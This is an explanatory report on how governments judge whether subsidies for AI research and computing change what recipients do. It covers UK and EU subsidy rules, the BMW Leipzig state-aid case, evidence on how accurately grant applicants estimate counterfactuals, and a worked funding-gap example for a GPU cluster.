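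The subsidy ratios in the UK government's *Research, Development and Innovation Streamlined Route Guidance* vary for two reasons. Smaller companies generally find it harder to raise capital, and the market failures that justify a subsidy are likely to be less severe in experimental development, which is closer to the market. Both reasons are plausible on average, but the ratios don't account for an individual company's finances. A company counts as small if it meets two of three conditions: turnover of no more than £10.2m, a balance sheet of no more than £5.1m, and no more than 50 employees. A thirty-person AI company with little revenue that has just raised £50m from investors meets the turnover and employee conditions, so it qualifies for the most generous ratio.

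Companies also have a reason to describe their work as research. The thirty-person company with a method for detecting sabotage could say that it is seeking new knowledge about how AI agents behave, or that it is validating a product under realistic conditions. For each £100,000 of computing, it would have to spend £43,000 of its own money under the first description and £122,000 under the second.

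Academic applicants to the open access call did not have to contribute anything or state their costs. This exemption follows from subsidy law, because funding for basic research is highly unlikely to count as a subsidy when it goes to a university that is not acting commercially, even if a small part of the university's activity is commercial. The UK government's reasoning concerns economic activity and does not address whether universities could have done the work anyway. The exemption applies equally to a group with a large grant from another funder.

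### What the streamlined route leaves out

The UK government intended to make its cloud awards through a "streamlined route". A UK authority must normally assess a subsidy or subsidy scheme against a set of legal principles, including the principle that a subsidy should change what the recipient does. For a streamlined route, ministers make that assessment once for a whole class of subsidies, and any UK authority can then make awards within the route's conditions without making its own. The *Research, Development and Innovation Streamlined Subsidy Scheme* (2023), from BEIS, then the business department, created the route for research, which runs until 4 January 2029. It was one of six such routes in April 2026, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Subsidy Control Act 2022*.

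The law therefore did not require anyone to decide whether a particular cloud award was additional. Before making an award, an authority must obtain the company's name and size, and the project's location, dates, expected outcomes and costs, with documents supporting the costs. The cloud call included a question about additionality even though this route does not require a statement of what the company would do without the award.

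BEIS included one rule as a substitute for a counterfactual test: an authority may not normally subsidise a project that has already started. The UK government reasons that a company which starts without a firm promise of support may well have been ready to go ahead without it. The rule is meant to secure an "incentive effect", the term used in EU law and UK guidance for aid that changes what the recipient does.

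The UK government calls a written application before work begins "necessary" to show that a subsidy will change behaviour, but it is not sufficient. The rule catches careless companies more easily than well-advised ones. A company that has already decided to run a test in September with its own money can apply in July and wait for the answer. It can even complete a feasibility study first, because this does not count as starting the main project.

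An authority may make an exception for a project that must start early to be viable, if the authority has given written permission. It may also support a project already under way if it believes the subsidy will widen or accelerate the work. These exceptions make sense, but the authority only has to believe that the project qualifies.

The route also limits awards for industrial research and experimental development to £3m per company per project or the support ratio, whichever is lower. A separate category for small and medium-sized firms covers innovation services, including cloud services, up to £500,000 or 50% of eligible costs. The UK government's guidance for the cloud call does not specify a category. A small company that receives the full £400,000 would have to spend about £171,000 of its own if the project counted as industrial research, £400,000 under the services category, and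 £489,000 for experimental development. Salaries count towards the costs of research and development projects, so a company may be able to meet part of its share with staff it already employs.

An applicant that exaggerates the difference an award would make faces little risk under the route. BEIS tells authorities to reserve the right to recover a subsidy used for another purpose, but a company that runs the promised project has used the money properly, even if it would have run the same project without help. An outright lie on the form could still be fraud. Competitors have no right to challenge an individual award at the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which reviews subsidies, if the award meets the route's conditions.

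### The Alignment Project's application pack

Safety researchers were offered better terms and asked fewer questions. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the fund covered 100% of eligible costs, normally between £50,000 and £1m per project, so recipients did not have to contribute. In the first stage, applicants had up to 500 words to describe the problem and their solution, 500 for deliverables and timing, and 200 for the budget. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for judging applications: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver.

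None of the boxes or criteria covered whether the work would happen without the grant. The innovation criterion came closest, because it ruled out incremental work, but another funder may be equally willing to fund a novel project. Shortlisted applicants then developed a full proposal and budget with help from an AISI researcher. Each funder in the coalition could apply its own criteria at that point, so some may have asked what would happen without the grant.

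Two other rules also helped to exclude work that would have happened without a grant. AISI would not pay for activities that were already somebody's statutory responsibility, which should exclude the tests that AI developers have to run by law. It also would not pay for activities that were "fully funded elsewhere", though a project with 80% of its money in place, or one that another funder was about to approve, could still qualify. Applicants had to declare any co-funding, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), and those declarations could help AISI estimate the chance that somebody else would have paid.

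AISI checked applicants' finances and would turn away any applicant that looked financially unstable. Innovate UK likewise refuses companies in financial difficulty. These checks protect public money from recipients that might collapse halfway through a project, but they also remove some of the applicants least able to pay for the work themselves. AISI had no matching check for applicants that could easily afford the work. Its closest rule was based on past public support rather than wealth. A business might be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in certain small subsidies over three financial years.

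The timing of payments matters for the same reason. AISI paid monthly in arrears, after reports on progress, and would consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. Its earlier grant terms made recipients wait until the project was complete, and AISI changed them to ease the strain on smaller organisations. If a six-month project costs £300,000, a recipient paid on completion must first find the full amount. With monthly payments, it needs about £50,000, plus enough to cover any delay. The old terms favoured organisations with cash to spare, which are more likely to be able to do the work without a grant.

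The fund has closed to applications. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, but AISI expects to offer more academic grants.

### A tax credit with no counterfactual test

Public support for AI also reaches companies through the tax system, where there may be no competition or assessor. Section 48D of the US tax code gives companies a credit for investing in factories that mainly make chips or chip-making equipment. The rate is 35% for property that comes into use after 2025, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near*. If all the spending on a $10bn chip factory qualifies, the owner receives $3.5bn, even if it would have built the factory without the credit.

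Each project must pass tests to qualify for the section 48D credit, but they concern the factory's purpose and the date construction begins. Under current law, construction must begin by 31 December 2026. A company can meet this deadline by starting significant physical work or by incurring at least 5% of the final cost, and must then keep the project moving. For the $10bn factory, 5% is $500m. If the cost later rises to $12bn, $500m is only 4.2%, and the company could lose the credit unless it had also begun physical work in time. Under the UK's streamlined route, by contrast, starting early counts against a project.

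A subsidy without a counterfactual test can still be good value, because the credit covers only 35% of the qualifying investment in each factory. If 70% of that investment would not have happened otherwise, each additional dollar of investment costs the public $0.35 ÷ 0.7, or $0.50. If only 20% is additional, it costs $1.75. The cost exceeds a dollar once the additional share falls below 35%.

Congress had not extended the deadline by mid-November 2026, when Michel (2026) argued in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* that it should let the credit expire on schedule. Michel writes for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes subsidies. Companies whose factories meet the deadline can still claim the credit when the factories come into use, so it will cost the public money for some time even if Congress lets it expire.

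The industry wants to keep Section 48D. Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Leaders Urge Congress to Boost Chip Policy to Win AI Race* (2026) reports that Jason Oxman, who leads a technology trade group, warned a congressional hearing in April that its expiry would be "a disaster for manufacturers". Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University told the same hearing that the goal should be to invest in what the industry will not do alone. Section 48D includes no way to identify such projects. Oxman's warning is a claim about what would happen without the subsidy, from a party that gains if Congress believes it. Answers on a grant application are similar claims, but Congress does not have to score Oxman's warning as a grant assessor would score those answers.

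## How accurate are applicants' own statements about what they would have done?

In a few trials of business grants and job training, researchers have compared what participants believed the programme did for them with the effect the trial measured. Participants were usually poor judges of what would have happened to them without the programme, even when no money depended on their answers. They were better at judging this for a group of people like themselves. No such comparison appears to have been published for AI grants, and some of the programmes are too new to have one. The UK's cloud call, for example, took applications in July 2026.

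### Lies, politeness and honest mistakes

Suppose the thirty-person company has a 40% chance of running its sabotage test without public computing time, but its director writes that it could not. The director may know about this chance and leave it out to win the computing time. Or the director may be trying to please the officials running the programme by giving the answer they seem to want. Or the company may not have worked out what it would do if refused, in which case the statement is wrong but sincere.

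The remedy depends on why a director's statement is wrong. Asking for documents or threatening to take the money back may deter a director who is lying. A director has less reason to please anyone if an outside researcher asks the question after the awards are settled. None of these steps helps with an honest mistake, because the director believes the wrong answer.

Applicants should mostly stop overstating on purpose once no award depends on their answer. Politeness may affect answers for longer, since recipients can still be grateful years later and may hope to apply again. Honest mistakes about what they would have done are just as likely as before. Researchers' surveys of applicants after grants are paid therefore roughly measure honest error, perhaps with some politeness mixed in. They can't show how much applicants deliberately exaggerate while an award is at stake, and none of the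 studies below measures that.

Before the award, the director has to forecast what will happen with the hours and without them. Afterwards, the director has to imagine only the outcome that didn't happen. This should be easier, but memory introduces new errors. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2012) describes a 1984 experiment by Conway and Ross, who randomly assigned people to a study-skills course that did not work. The participants still reported that it had helped, because they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time.

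A company that has received GPU hours may misremember its earlier shortage in the same way. Its application at least records how the company described that shortage before the award, though the company had a reason to exaggerate it.

### The winners and losers of a Nigerian competition

The closest parallel to a grant programme is YouWiN!, a national business plan competition that Nigeria launched in late 2011. It drew almost 24,000 applications in its first year, and winners received an average of $50,000. That is roughly the value of a small award of AI computing time, though that amount buys more in Nigeria.

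In *Identifying and Spurring Entrepreneurship* (2015), World Bank economist McKenzie studied 729 award winners chosen at random from 1,841 semi-finalists. The 1,112 who lost the draw show how the winners would have fared, on average, without the money. Winning raised the chance of having a firm with ten or more workers by over 20 percentage points.

In *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2018) surveyed applicants three years after they applied, asking the winners to imagine that they had lost and the losers to imagine that they had won. Each estimated the percentage chance that they would be running a firm, how many employees they would have, and what their monthly sales would be.

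Winners thought that without the award they would be doing worse than the losers actually were, so they overestimated how much the money had helped their firms survive and grow. Losers thought that with the award their firms would have grown much more than the winners' firms actually had. They were about right on their chance of running a firm, but McKenzie points out that this may be because the true effect was near its upper limit. If 95% of winners were running firms, for example, losers could overestimate that chance by at most five points.

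The losers seem to have honestly misjudged what $50,000 would do, though some may have exaggerated out of disappointment. Self-interest and politeness don't easily explain their answers, because they had received nothing and their answers could no longer win them the award. The winners' error is more relevant to a grant application, because applicants have to say what would happen without the money. Their error also made the grant look better.

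An authority could still rank applicants correctly if they all overstated the effect of an award by the same amount, say 30 percentage points. But McKenzie found that the answers did not show which groups of participants had gained most.

These results may still understate how accurate applicants are. McKenzie asked about sales and staff numbers at fast-changing firms, and these depend on customers, competitors and luck. On a grant form, applicants mainly say what they would decide, such as whether the company would run a particular test. Directors have more control over such decisions and may predict them better.

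### Why young women in Nairobi did better

*A Firm of One's Own* (Brudevold-Newman, Honorati and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial with women aged 18 and 19 in three of Nairobi's poorest neighbourhoods. A lottery determined which applicants were offered a franchise programme, with training, start-up capital and mentoring from the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, and which were offered an unconditional cash grant of $239. The rest formed a comparison group. Between 14 and 22 months after the programmes, 24.3% of the comparison group were self-employed. The share was about 12 or 13 percentage points higher among women offered either the franchise programme or the grant.

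The researchers asked each participant to think of 100 women from her neighbourhood who had applied but not got in, and to say how many were running their own business. They then asked the same about 100 women who had got in. The difference between the two numbers is the participant's implied estimate of the programme's effect.

| Programme | Believed effect on self-employment | Measured effect | Gap |
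|---|---|---|---|
| Franchise | 12.3 points | 11.9 points | 0.4 too high |
| Cash grant | 10.6 points | 12.9 points | 2.3 too low |

The close match is partly luck, because the measured effects are uncertain by roughly 7 to 9 points either way. Participants were less accurate about paid work for others. Women in the franchise programme estimated its effect on this work well, but those who received cash grants were less accurate, though they got the direction of the effect right.

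The same women made poor estimates about themselves. Franchise participants rated their chances of running a business without the programme so highly that the programme appeared to have reduced self-employment. About 36% of them were self-employed, so their average estimate must have been above 36%, when the true figure was about 24%.

Brudevold-Newman and colleagues offer two psychological explanations. People who have learned how to run a business find it hard to remember not knowing how, and people tend to credit success to themselves more than to outside help. About a quarter of the women also struggled with probabilities and could not say whether rain or sun was more likely given a 75% chance of rain and a 25% chance of sun. The researchers therefore offered answers in words as well, from "definitely" to "definitely not".

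The question about 100 women has another advantage, which a little algebra shows. Let γ be the true rate of self-employment without the programme and β the programme's true effect, so that the rate among participants is γ + β. Participants believe the rate without it is γ̃, and the effect is β̃. When they imagine themselves and not other people, they add a further α̃. Subtracting their answers about themselves from the actual rate among participants gives

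(γ + β) − (γ̃ + α̃) = β + (γ − γ̃) − α̃

This is wrong if participants misjudge the general rate, and wrong again if they think they are special. Asking about similar people both with and without the programme gives

(γ̃ + β̃) − γ̃ = β̃

which is their belief about the effect alone, because any error about the general rate cancels out. Suppose the true rates are 24% without the programme and 36% with it, but participants believe they are 30% and 42%, and put their own chances without it at 40%:

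| Method | Calculation | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rate minus own chances without the programme | 36 − 40 | −4 points |
| Actual rate minus believed rate for similar people without it | 36 − 30 | 6 points |
| Believed rates for similar people, with and without it | 42 − 30 | 12 points |

Only the last method recovers the 12 points that participants believe the programme added, which in this example is also the true effect.

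When asked about themselves, the Nigerian winners overestimated how much the award had helped, while the Kenyan women underestimated how much their programme had. Because honest errors can run in either direction, an authority can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount from every claim.

In Kenya, the same women answered both kinds of question about the same outcome, so asking them about other people instead of themselves must explain much of the improvement. Other differences between the two studies probably also helped. People can easily see whether a neighbour runs a business, but few know the monthly sales of a firm they don't own. The Kenyan programme also had only a modest effect on self-employment, which is common, while the Nigerians had to imagine firms transformed by $50,000.

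For AI grants, the equivalent question would be how many of 100 similar companies would run a comparable project if they were refused a grant. The head of a university group may have a fair idea because they have watched colleagues look for computing time elsewhere. A start-up's director may know much less, because companies rarely announce the experiments they have dropped. Even a good answer would describe the type of applicant rather than the particular one, and applicants could exaggerate it too.

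### Job training that most participants praised

The United States ran a much larger trial under the Job Training Partnership Act, its main training programme for disadvantaged people in the 1980s and 1990s. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2006), in an earlier paper of the same title, report that 20,601 people at 16 sites took part in a lottery, in which applicants usually had a two-thirds chance of a place. About 18 months later, interviewers asked participants whether the programme had helped them get a job or do better at work. They could answer only yes or no. The answers look very different beside the measured effects on their earnings:

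| Group | Answered yes | Effect on earnings over 18 months | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult men | 63% | +$538 | ±$743 |
| Adult women | 65% | +$751 | ±$463 |
| Young men | 67% | −$777 | ±$908 |
| Young women | 72% | −$45 | ±$578 |

The groups that gained more from the programme were no more likely to answer yes. Young women were the most positive, although the programme had almost no measured effect on their earnings. Adult women were the only group with a clear gain, and they were less positive than either group of young people. The answers are percentages and the gains are dollar amounts, so they can't be compared exactly.

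Four groups are too few to establish much, so Smith and colleagues also looked within them. They used the trial to predict each person's gain based on their characteristics, and compared these predictions with the answers. Of 64 comparisons, covering different groups and measures of earnings and employment, only five were statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about three. Two of the five were positive and three were negative.

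In a second method, the researchers assumed that training did not change how people ranked in earnings, and compared equally ranked people with and without training. The answers then tracked the gains fairly well among adult women and hardly at all among adult men, and were negatively related to the gains among young people.

Participants seem to have answered a simpler question than the one the interviewers asked. Their answers were related to their current earnings, how much their earnings had changed since before the programme, and the type of training they had received. Smith and colleagues suggest that people who can't easily work out what would have happened without the programme may instead compare their lives before and after it, or assume that an expensive service must have done more good.

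A laboratory could misjudge the effect of a computing grant in two ways. If it publishes twice as many safety results after receiving 1 million GPU hours, it may credit the grant when the cause was a new hire. It may also assume that 1 million hours made more difference than 50,000 would have, even if it would have bought most of the million itself without the grant.

### How many firms do American incentives tip?

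American states and cities offer companies tax breaks and grants to invest locally, usually on the premise that the investment would not happen there "but for" the incentive. The phrase became common in the 1980s with federal grants for urban redevelopment, when officials worried that public money would replace private money. It was later applied to all kinds of incentives. According to *Estimating the Influence of Incentives on Investment Decisions* (2020), from the Center for Regional Economic Competitiveness and the consultancy Smart Incentives, agencies that favour incentives tend to credit them with 100% of a project's benefits.

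The share of recipients whose decisions depend on the incentive is probably far lower than their own statements suggest. Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies and concluded that typical incentives probably change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive them.

Many of these studies infer firms' decisions from job numbers instead of observing them directly. Suppose firms with incentives add 1,000 jobs, while a group of similar firms without them adds 800. The incentives then appear responsible for 200 of the 1,000 jobs, or 20%. Other studies compare job growth across counties. Others use estimates of how strongly business activity responds to costs. If a 1% cut in costs raises activity in a state by 5%, an incentive worth 2% of costs should raise it by about 10%. About 9% of the resulting activity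 (10 ÷ 110) would then be due to the incentive.

Bartik thinks many of the estimates are too high, mainly because firms tend to apply for incentives when they are about to expand. These firms would probably have outgrown the comparison firms anyway. If the firms in the first example would have added 950 jobs without help, the incentives were responsible for 5% of the jobs, not 20%. The estimates can also be too low, for instance if struggling places offer the most generous incentives and then continue to struggle.

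The Upjohn Institute's *How Effective Are Local Economic Development Incentives?*, a summary from the research organisation where Bartik works, gives the median for each group of estimates:

| Estimates | Median share of firms tipped |
|---|---|
| Probably too high (the majority) | 23.5% |
| Probably too low | 0% |
| No obvious bias | 3.4% |
| All | 12.7% |

If incentives cause 12.7% of the jobs at the firms they help, the average package is worth slightly more than it costs, but at 3.4% it is worth less. A state that credits its incentives with all of those jobs overstates their effect about eightfold in the first case and 29-fold in the second.

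The closest available comparison between company statements and an outside estimate comes from Michigan, whose business development programme gives grants to projects it calls highly competitive. The 2020 paper describes how a team scored 41 of these projects on seven factors, using application forms, officials' internal memos and public information. For most projects, the team estimated the grant's influence on the company's decision at around 50–70%.

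Half of the possible score came from two factors: whether the company had credibly considered other locations, and whether it had described a specific financing gap or disadvantage. A company that already operates in several places gets 0.15 points out of 1. If it scores nothing on the other factors, it falls in the lowest of five bands, with an estimated influence of 10%. If it also names a rival site outside its own operations and describes a specific financing gap, it gains 0.25 for each, and its total of 0.65 puts it in the 70% band. The team assessed whether claims were credible, but the method still gives a company's own account a great deal of weight.

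A method that relies on what applicants write gave a much higher answer (50–70%) than methods that compare outcomes (Bartik's 2–25%), but the gap doesn't prove that the Michigan companies exaggerated. Nobody measured the grants' effect on those 41 projects separately, and the team argues that a discretionary grant that pays for results should influence more decisions than an automatic tax break. The team also admits that its weights depended heavily on professional judgment.

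Bartik's range should not be applied directly to AI grants, because typical incentives cover a small part of an investment's cost and mostly affect where it happens. The Alignment Project paid all of a project's eligible costs, which should change more decisions than paying a few per cent. The range fits data-centre subsidies better, and the earlier rough estimate of 10% for new capacity falls within it. Virginia's estimate of 90% for its exemption is far above the range and would be exceptional even for a single state.

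### Which wording works best

*Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) examines two job-programme trials alongside the training trial, and they suggest that the wording of the question matters. One tested Supported Work, an intensive US programme for people with serious difficulties finding jobs, including former prisoners and long-term welfare recipients. Interviewers asked participants whether the programme had prepared them to get a regular job, and their yes-or-no answers had no consistent relationship with its measured effects.

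The other was of Jobs First, a Connecticut programme that put a time limit on welfare payments and let people keep more of what they earned. Participants said how far they agreed that the time limit had made them go to work sooner than they otherwise would have. Their answers were modestly related to the measured effects, especially among older participants. Smith and colleagues think the wording may be the reason. The statement was directly about the counterfactual, and about a specific decision that was up to the respondent. But the programme and its participants were also different, so a single success is weak evidence that the wording mattered.

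Researchers have tested very few wordings in this way. After more than a decade of looking, Smith and colleagues knew of only three earlier studies, and their own work had inspired two of them.

| Wording | Where tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did it help or prepare you? Yes or no | US job training, Supported Work | No consistent relationship with measured effects |
| I acted sooner than I would have: four levels of agreement | Jobs First | Modest relationship |
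| Percentage chance for your own firm | Nigeria | Winners overestimated the effect; losers were about right |
| How many of 100 similar people, with and without it? | Kenya | Within 2.3 points for self-employment |
| What would you cut first? | None of these trials | Unknown |

A yes-or-no answer also leaves out the size of the effect. Suppose one programme gives 20% of its participants a gain of 10, and another gives 10% of its participants a gain of 40. More participants will answer yes in the first programme, but its average effect per participant is half as large (2 against 4).

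Percentages solve that problem, because an authority can average them and compare the average with what happens to refused applicants. But at a conference that McKenzie summarised in the World Bank's *What's New in Measuring Subjective Expectations?*, researchers reported that answers cluster at 0, 50 and 100. Someone who answers 50% may mean an even chance, or may have no idea. The economist Charles Manski proposed following up by asking whether the number was exact and, if not, what range the person had in mind. If a director answers "50%, meaning anywhere from 20% to 80%", the authority learns that the company doesn't know. People also tend to exaggerate the chance of an unlikely event when a question singles it out.

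Applicants can be asked, "What would you cut first?", which is a choice managers really make. A laboratory might reply that, with £400,000 less, it would delay hiring two engineers and still run the safety test. That would suggest that a grant for the test would in effect pay for the engineers. But any applicant who sees the purpose of the question will say it would cut the project named in its application.

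Smith and colleagues also warn that vague questions let respondents choose their own outcome and their own time period. The cloud call's question, "what difference would AIRR support make?", has this fault. One company could answer it with extra experiments and another with faster ones, and assessors would have no common scale for comparing them. An authority could keep that question, since it invites honest answers about partial effects, and add two more precise ones:

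- What is the percentage chance that, without this award, your company would run this test at half the proposed scale or more by the end of next year?
- Of 100 similar companies that we refuse, how many would run a comparable test by then?

Without the condition about scale, a company planning a slightly smaller test could truthfully answer 0%. Nobody has tested these questions on AI grant applicants. Better wording won't stop a company from lying, but it makes a false answer easier to spot if the authority refuses the grant and the company runs the test anyway.

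An authority can still use inaccurate answers if it knows how they relate to behaviour. Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021) develop methods for combining hypothetical answers with data on real choices. If half of the refused applicants who had given themselves a 20% chance of going ahead did so, the authority could read "20%" as 50% in the next round. This would work only while applicants kept answering in the same way. Those who learned about the adjustment would have a reason to write a lower number, and once most of them wrote 0%, the authority could no longer use the answers to tell applicants apart.

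## How can an authority check the claim before it pays?

An authority can check an applicant's account of what it would do without a grant against documents the applicant wrote for another purpose, such as forecasts for a board deciding whether to buy chips or a bank deciding whether to lend. These documents are useful because the board and the bank want an honest forecast. The European Commission relies on such documents when it examines large subsidies, and in one case it cut a car maker's aid by more than 60% because of them. They are less useful when the applicant knew in advance that officials would read them, or when the answer depends on a forecast nobody can check.

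### The European test, step by step

EU governments need the Commission's approval to subsidise a company, unless the subsidy meets the conditions of a general exemption. The Commission examines, among other things, whether research aid leads the company to do more research, according to LexBlog's *The Commission has revised its framework for State aid for research* (2022). This is called the incentive effect, and proving it for a large individual award may take four steps.

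The company must first apply before it starts work. As with the UK's streamlined route, this catches only companies that commit themselves too early.

The government must then describe what the company would do without the aid. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2016/632* (2014), a ruling on a BMW plant, sets out two answers that the Commission accepted for large regional investments. Either the company would not invest at all, because the project would be unprofitable everywhere, or it would invest somewhere else. The answer must be realistic, and it helps if it is specific. Suppose a laboratory asks for £10m for safety tests and says that without the grant it would spend £7m and leave out the two largest models. Officials can then look for a £7m budget, which a company with that plan should have. They would have nothing to look for if the laboratory said only that it would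 do less.

The third step is to prove the scenario from the company's own documents. The burden of proof is on the government, and the Commission invites it to submit financial reports, internal business plans and comparisons of investment options. These should predate the decision, since documents written later cannot have influenced it.

Finally, the government must show that the aid is no larger than necessary to fill the funding gap. If the company would not have invested at all, the aid may raise the project's return only to a normal level for that company or industry. If it would have invested elsewhere, the aid may cover only the difference in net cost between the two sites. A company that needs aid can therefore still ask for more than these limits allow.

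Most European aid does not go through all four steps. Governments reported 6,509 aid measures under the general exemption in 2024, or 69% of all active measures, according to the European Commission's *Review of the General Block Exemption Regulation*. Under that exemption, national authorities have to check the counterfactual only for large companies that receive aid outside any scheme, according to Lexxion's *Presumed v Actual Compatibility of State aid with the Internal Market*. For most other aid, applying before work starts is enough.

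### Principles C and D in the UK

UK authorities assess their own subsidies instead of having to persuade the Commission. They use seven principles in the Subsidy Control Act 2022, two of which concern the counterfactual. Principle C is that a subsidy should change the recipient's behaviour in a way that serves the policy's aim and would not happen without the subsidy. Principle D is that a subsidy should not normally pay for costs the recipient would have funded anyway.

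A project may be work that would not otherwise happen, yet the grant may cover a cost the company would have paid anyway. Suppose a thirty-person company has signed a cloud contract that runs until December, and would normally use the servers to develop its product. It asks for a grant to cover the cloud bill while it runs a sabotage test on the servers. The company may not have run the test without the grant, but it owes the bill either way. A project seldom adds spending without adding work, because a company that would have run the whole test anyway would also have paid for it.

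The two principles therefore call for different evidence. For Principle C, officials should ask for the plan and budget the company had before it heard about the grant, and find out what similar companies have done without a grant. For Principle D, they need the payroll, leases and supplier contracts, which show the costs the company has already committed to. An authority that is still designing a scheme has no applicants to collect these records from, but it can look at what refused applicants did after earlier rounds and make existing costs ineligible.

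### BMW's plant in Leipzig

In December 2009, BMW's board decided to build the i3, an electric car with a carbon-fibre body, at its plant in Leipzig. Leipzig is in Saxony, which was poorer than the German average and qualified for regional aid. In 2011, BMW decided to make a hybrid sports car, the i8, on the same production lines. The investment came to €392m, and Germany asked the European Commission to approve a tax allowance of €49m. Germany later reduced this to €48.1m, worth €45,257,273 after discounting.

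The rule about applying before work starts did not help here. Work on the i3 project began in the same month as the board's decision, almost a year before Germany notified the Commission. But German law automatically entitled every qualifying company to the allowance, so BMW could count on it, subject to the Commission's approval, without applying for a discretionary award.

Germany first argued that the project would have been unprofitable anywhere without aid. By its own figures, the allowance raised the expected return by only about one percentage point, to between 1% and 9% a year (the exact figure is redacted in the published decision). BMW's cost of capital was 12%. The Commission concluded that such a small increase could not explain the decision to invest, since the return remained far below BMW's usual standard even with the aid. BMW evidently had other reasons to invest, as it wanted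 to master technologies it expected to need later and had already formed an alliance with a carbon-fibre producer.

Germany had better evidence for its second argument, which was about location. Papers from December 2009 showed that BMW had considered sites in the United States or Canada, Mexico and China before narrowing the choice to Leipzig and Munich. They also showed that Munich would have been €17m cheaper than Leipzig over the life of the project, and they discussed aid of about €50m. The Commission accepted that the aid had brought the plant to Leipzig, but €17m would have been enough to cancel Munich's advantage, so it approved that amount and refused the other €28,257,273.

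Germany tried to close the gap by listing €29m in further costs at Leipzig, which would have brought the total to €46m, about the amount it had requested. The list dated from September 2012, when the investigation had been open for more than a year. The Commission rejected it as neither genuine nor drawn up at the time of any investment decision. Some of the costs came from adding the i8, which BMW had decided on separately and without comparing sites.

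BMW challenged the decision, but the EU's General Court dismissed its case in *Bayerische Motoren Werke v Commission* (2017). DW's *ECJ judges reject BMW appeal* (2019) reports that BMW then lost at the Court of Justice. BMW had told that court that its board chose Leipzig expecting about €50m and never considered €17m. In *Bayerische Motoren Werke AG and Freistaat Sachsen v European Commission* (2019), the court declined to reassess the facts, which is not its role in an appeal. It also held that aid beyond the necessary amount is not lawful just because it does not harm competition.

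BMW also argued that it should get at least €22.5m, €5.5m more than the Commission allowed, because Germany could have granted up to that amount without notifying the Commission. The court disagreed. As Lexxion explains, that threshold only determines who checks the aid first, and the exemption then in force also required proof that the aid was necessary.

The Commission may have allowed too much aid, even though the sums are clear. Leipzig had room to expand production quickly and Munich did not, but BMW never put a price on this advantage. If it was worth more than €17m to the board, BMW would have chosen Leipzig without aid. The Commission left the advantage out of the calculation because it would matter only after the project's seven-year life, though a car maker may well plan further ahead than that. The aid also moved the plant within Germany, so the investment was additional for Saxony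 but not for the country.

The board papers were persuasive partly because a company writing them to justify €50m of aid would hardly have put the difference at €17m. Companies that have read the decision know that the difference stated in the board paper limits the aid, so they can write the next paper to show a larger one.

### A funding gap for a computing cluster

Suppose a company wants public money to help it build a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors and rent them out. It supplies these forecasts, all of them invented for this example:

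- The cluster costs £45m to build.
- Customers pay £3 per GPU hour.
- Customers use 70% of the available hours.
- Power, staff and space cost £5m a year.
- The chips last four years and are then worth nothing.
- The company needs a return of 12% a year.

A thousand processors supply 8.76 million hours a year. At 70% utilisation, customers buy 6.13 million of them for £18.4m, which leaves £13.4m after running costs. The funding gap is the cost of building the cluster minus the present value of those yearly surpluses:

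gap = *I* − Σ (*puH* − *C*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

*I* is the building cost, *p* the price per hour, *u* the utilisation, *H* the hours available in a year, *C* the yearly running cost and *r* the required return. The sum runs over each year *t* of the chips' life. Four years of £13.4m, discounted at 12%, are worth £40.7m. That is £4.3m less than the building cost, so a grant of £4.3m would make the company just willing to build.

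Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption | Value of four years' surpluses, or as stated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | £40.7m | Gap of £4.3m |
| Utilisation of 75% | £44.7m | Gap of £0.3m |
| Utilisation of 80% | £48.7m | No gap, £3.7m to spare |
| Chips last five years | £48.3m over five years | No gap, £3.3m to spare |
| Chips last three years | £32.2m over three years | Gap of £12.8m |
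| Price 10% lower | £35.1m | Gap of £9.9m |
| Required return of 10% | £42.5m | Gap of £2.5m |

The company breaks even at 75.4% utilisation. An applicant that privately expects 80% can write 70% on the form and make a profitable project seem to need £4.3m. It could also report utilisation accurately and leave out the resale value of the chips, since a spreadsheet with no line for resale would look normal. If it could sell the chips after four years for £6.8m, or 15% of what the cluster cost, the £4.3m gap would disappear.

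Officials can check some of these numbers against the company's other records. If it already runs a cluster, they can ask how many hours customers use. If its accounts spread the cost of existing chips over six years, it should explain why the new ones will last only four. The best check is to ask for the financial model it gave its lenders, because an applicant that forecasts 70% usage to the authority has a strong reason to forecast 80% to the bank. A forecast can also go out of date. Rental prices for some chips have risen sharply over the past year, and in this example a rise of only 10% would turn the gap into a surplus of £1.3m.

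A grant can also be suspiciously small. If a company forecasts a gap of £4.3m but says it will build the cluster for a grant of £1m, either its forecast is too pessimistic or it has reasons to build that are not in the spreadsheet. Germany's first argument about BMW failed for this reason.

The calculation must also include any alternative the company has. Suppose it could instead build a smaller cluster that would leave it £2m better off. A grant of £4.3m would only bring the large cluster to break-even, so the company would still prefer the small one. It would need £6.3m to choose the large one.

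Funding-gap calculations suit infrastructure better than research. The company with the sabotage test has no hourly price or utilisation rate to forecast. Its funding gap depends on how much it expects the results to improve its own products, and the only estimate of that may be the director's guess. Officials would do better to ask what the company has paid for similar tests than to rely on a spreadsheet, which can make the guess look precise.

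### Records that would test an AI applicant's claim

AI companies leave plenty of evidence of their plans. Computing capacity is expensive and scarce, so a company that plans to run a large experiment usually has to book it, recruit people or raise money months ahead.

| Record | What it can show | How an applicant could stage it |
|---|---|---|
| Board papers | Whether directors had approved the project, and on what forecast | Postpone the vote, or add a pessimistic forecast |
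| Chip orders | A commitment to buy, with a date, a quantity and often a deposit | Delay signing, or order through another company in the group |
| Cloud reservations | Hours the company has already agreed to pay for | Book them for general use and not for the project |
| Power contracts | Where and when a cluster could run, often years ahead | Describe the capacity as intended for other work |
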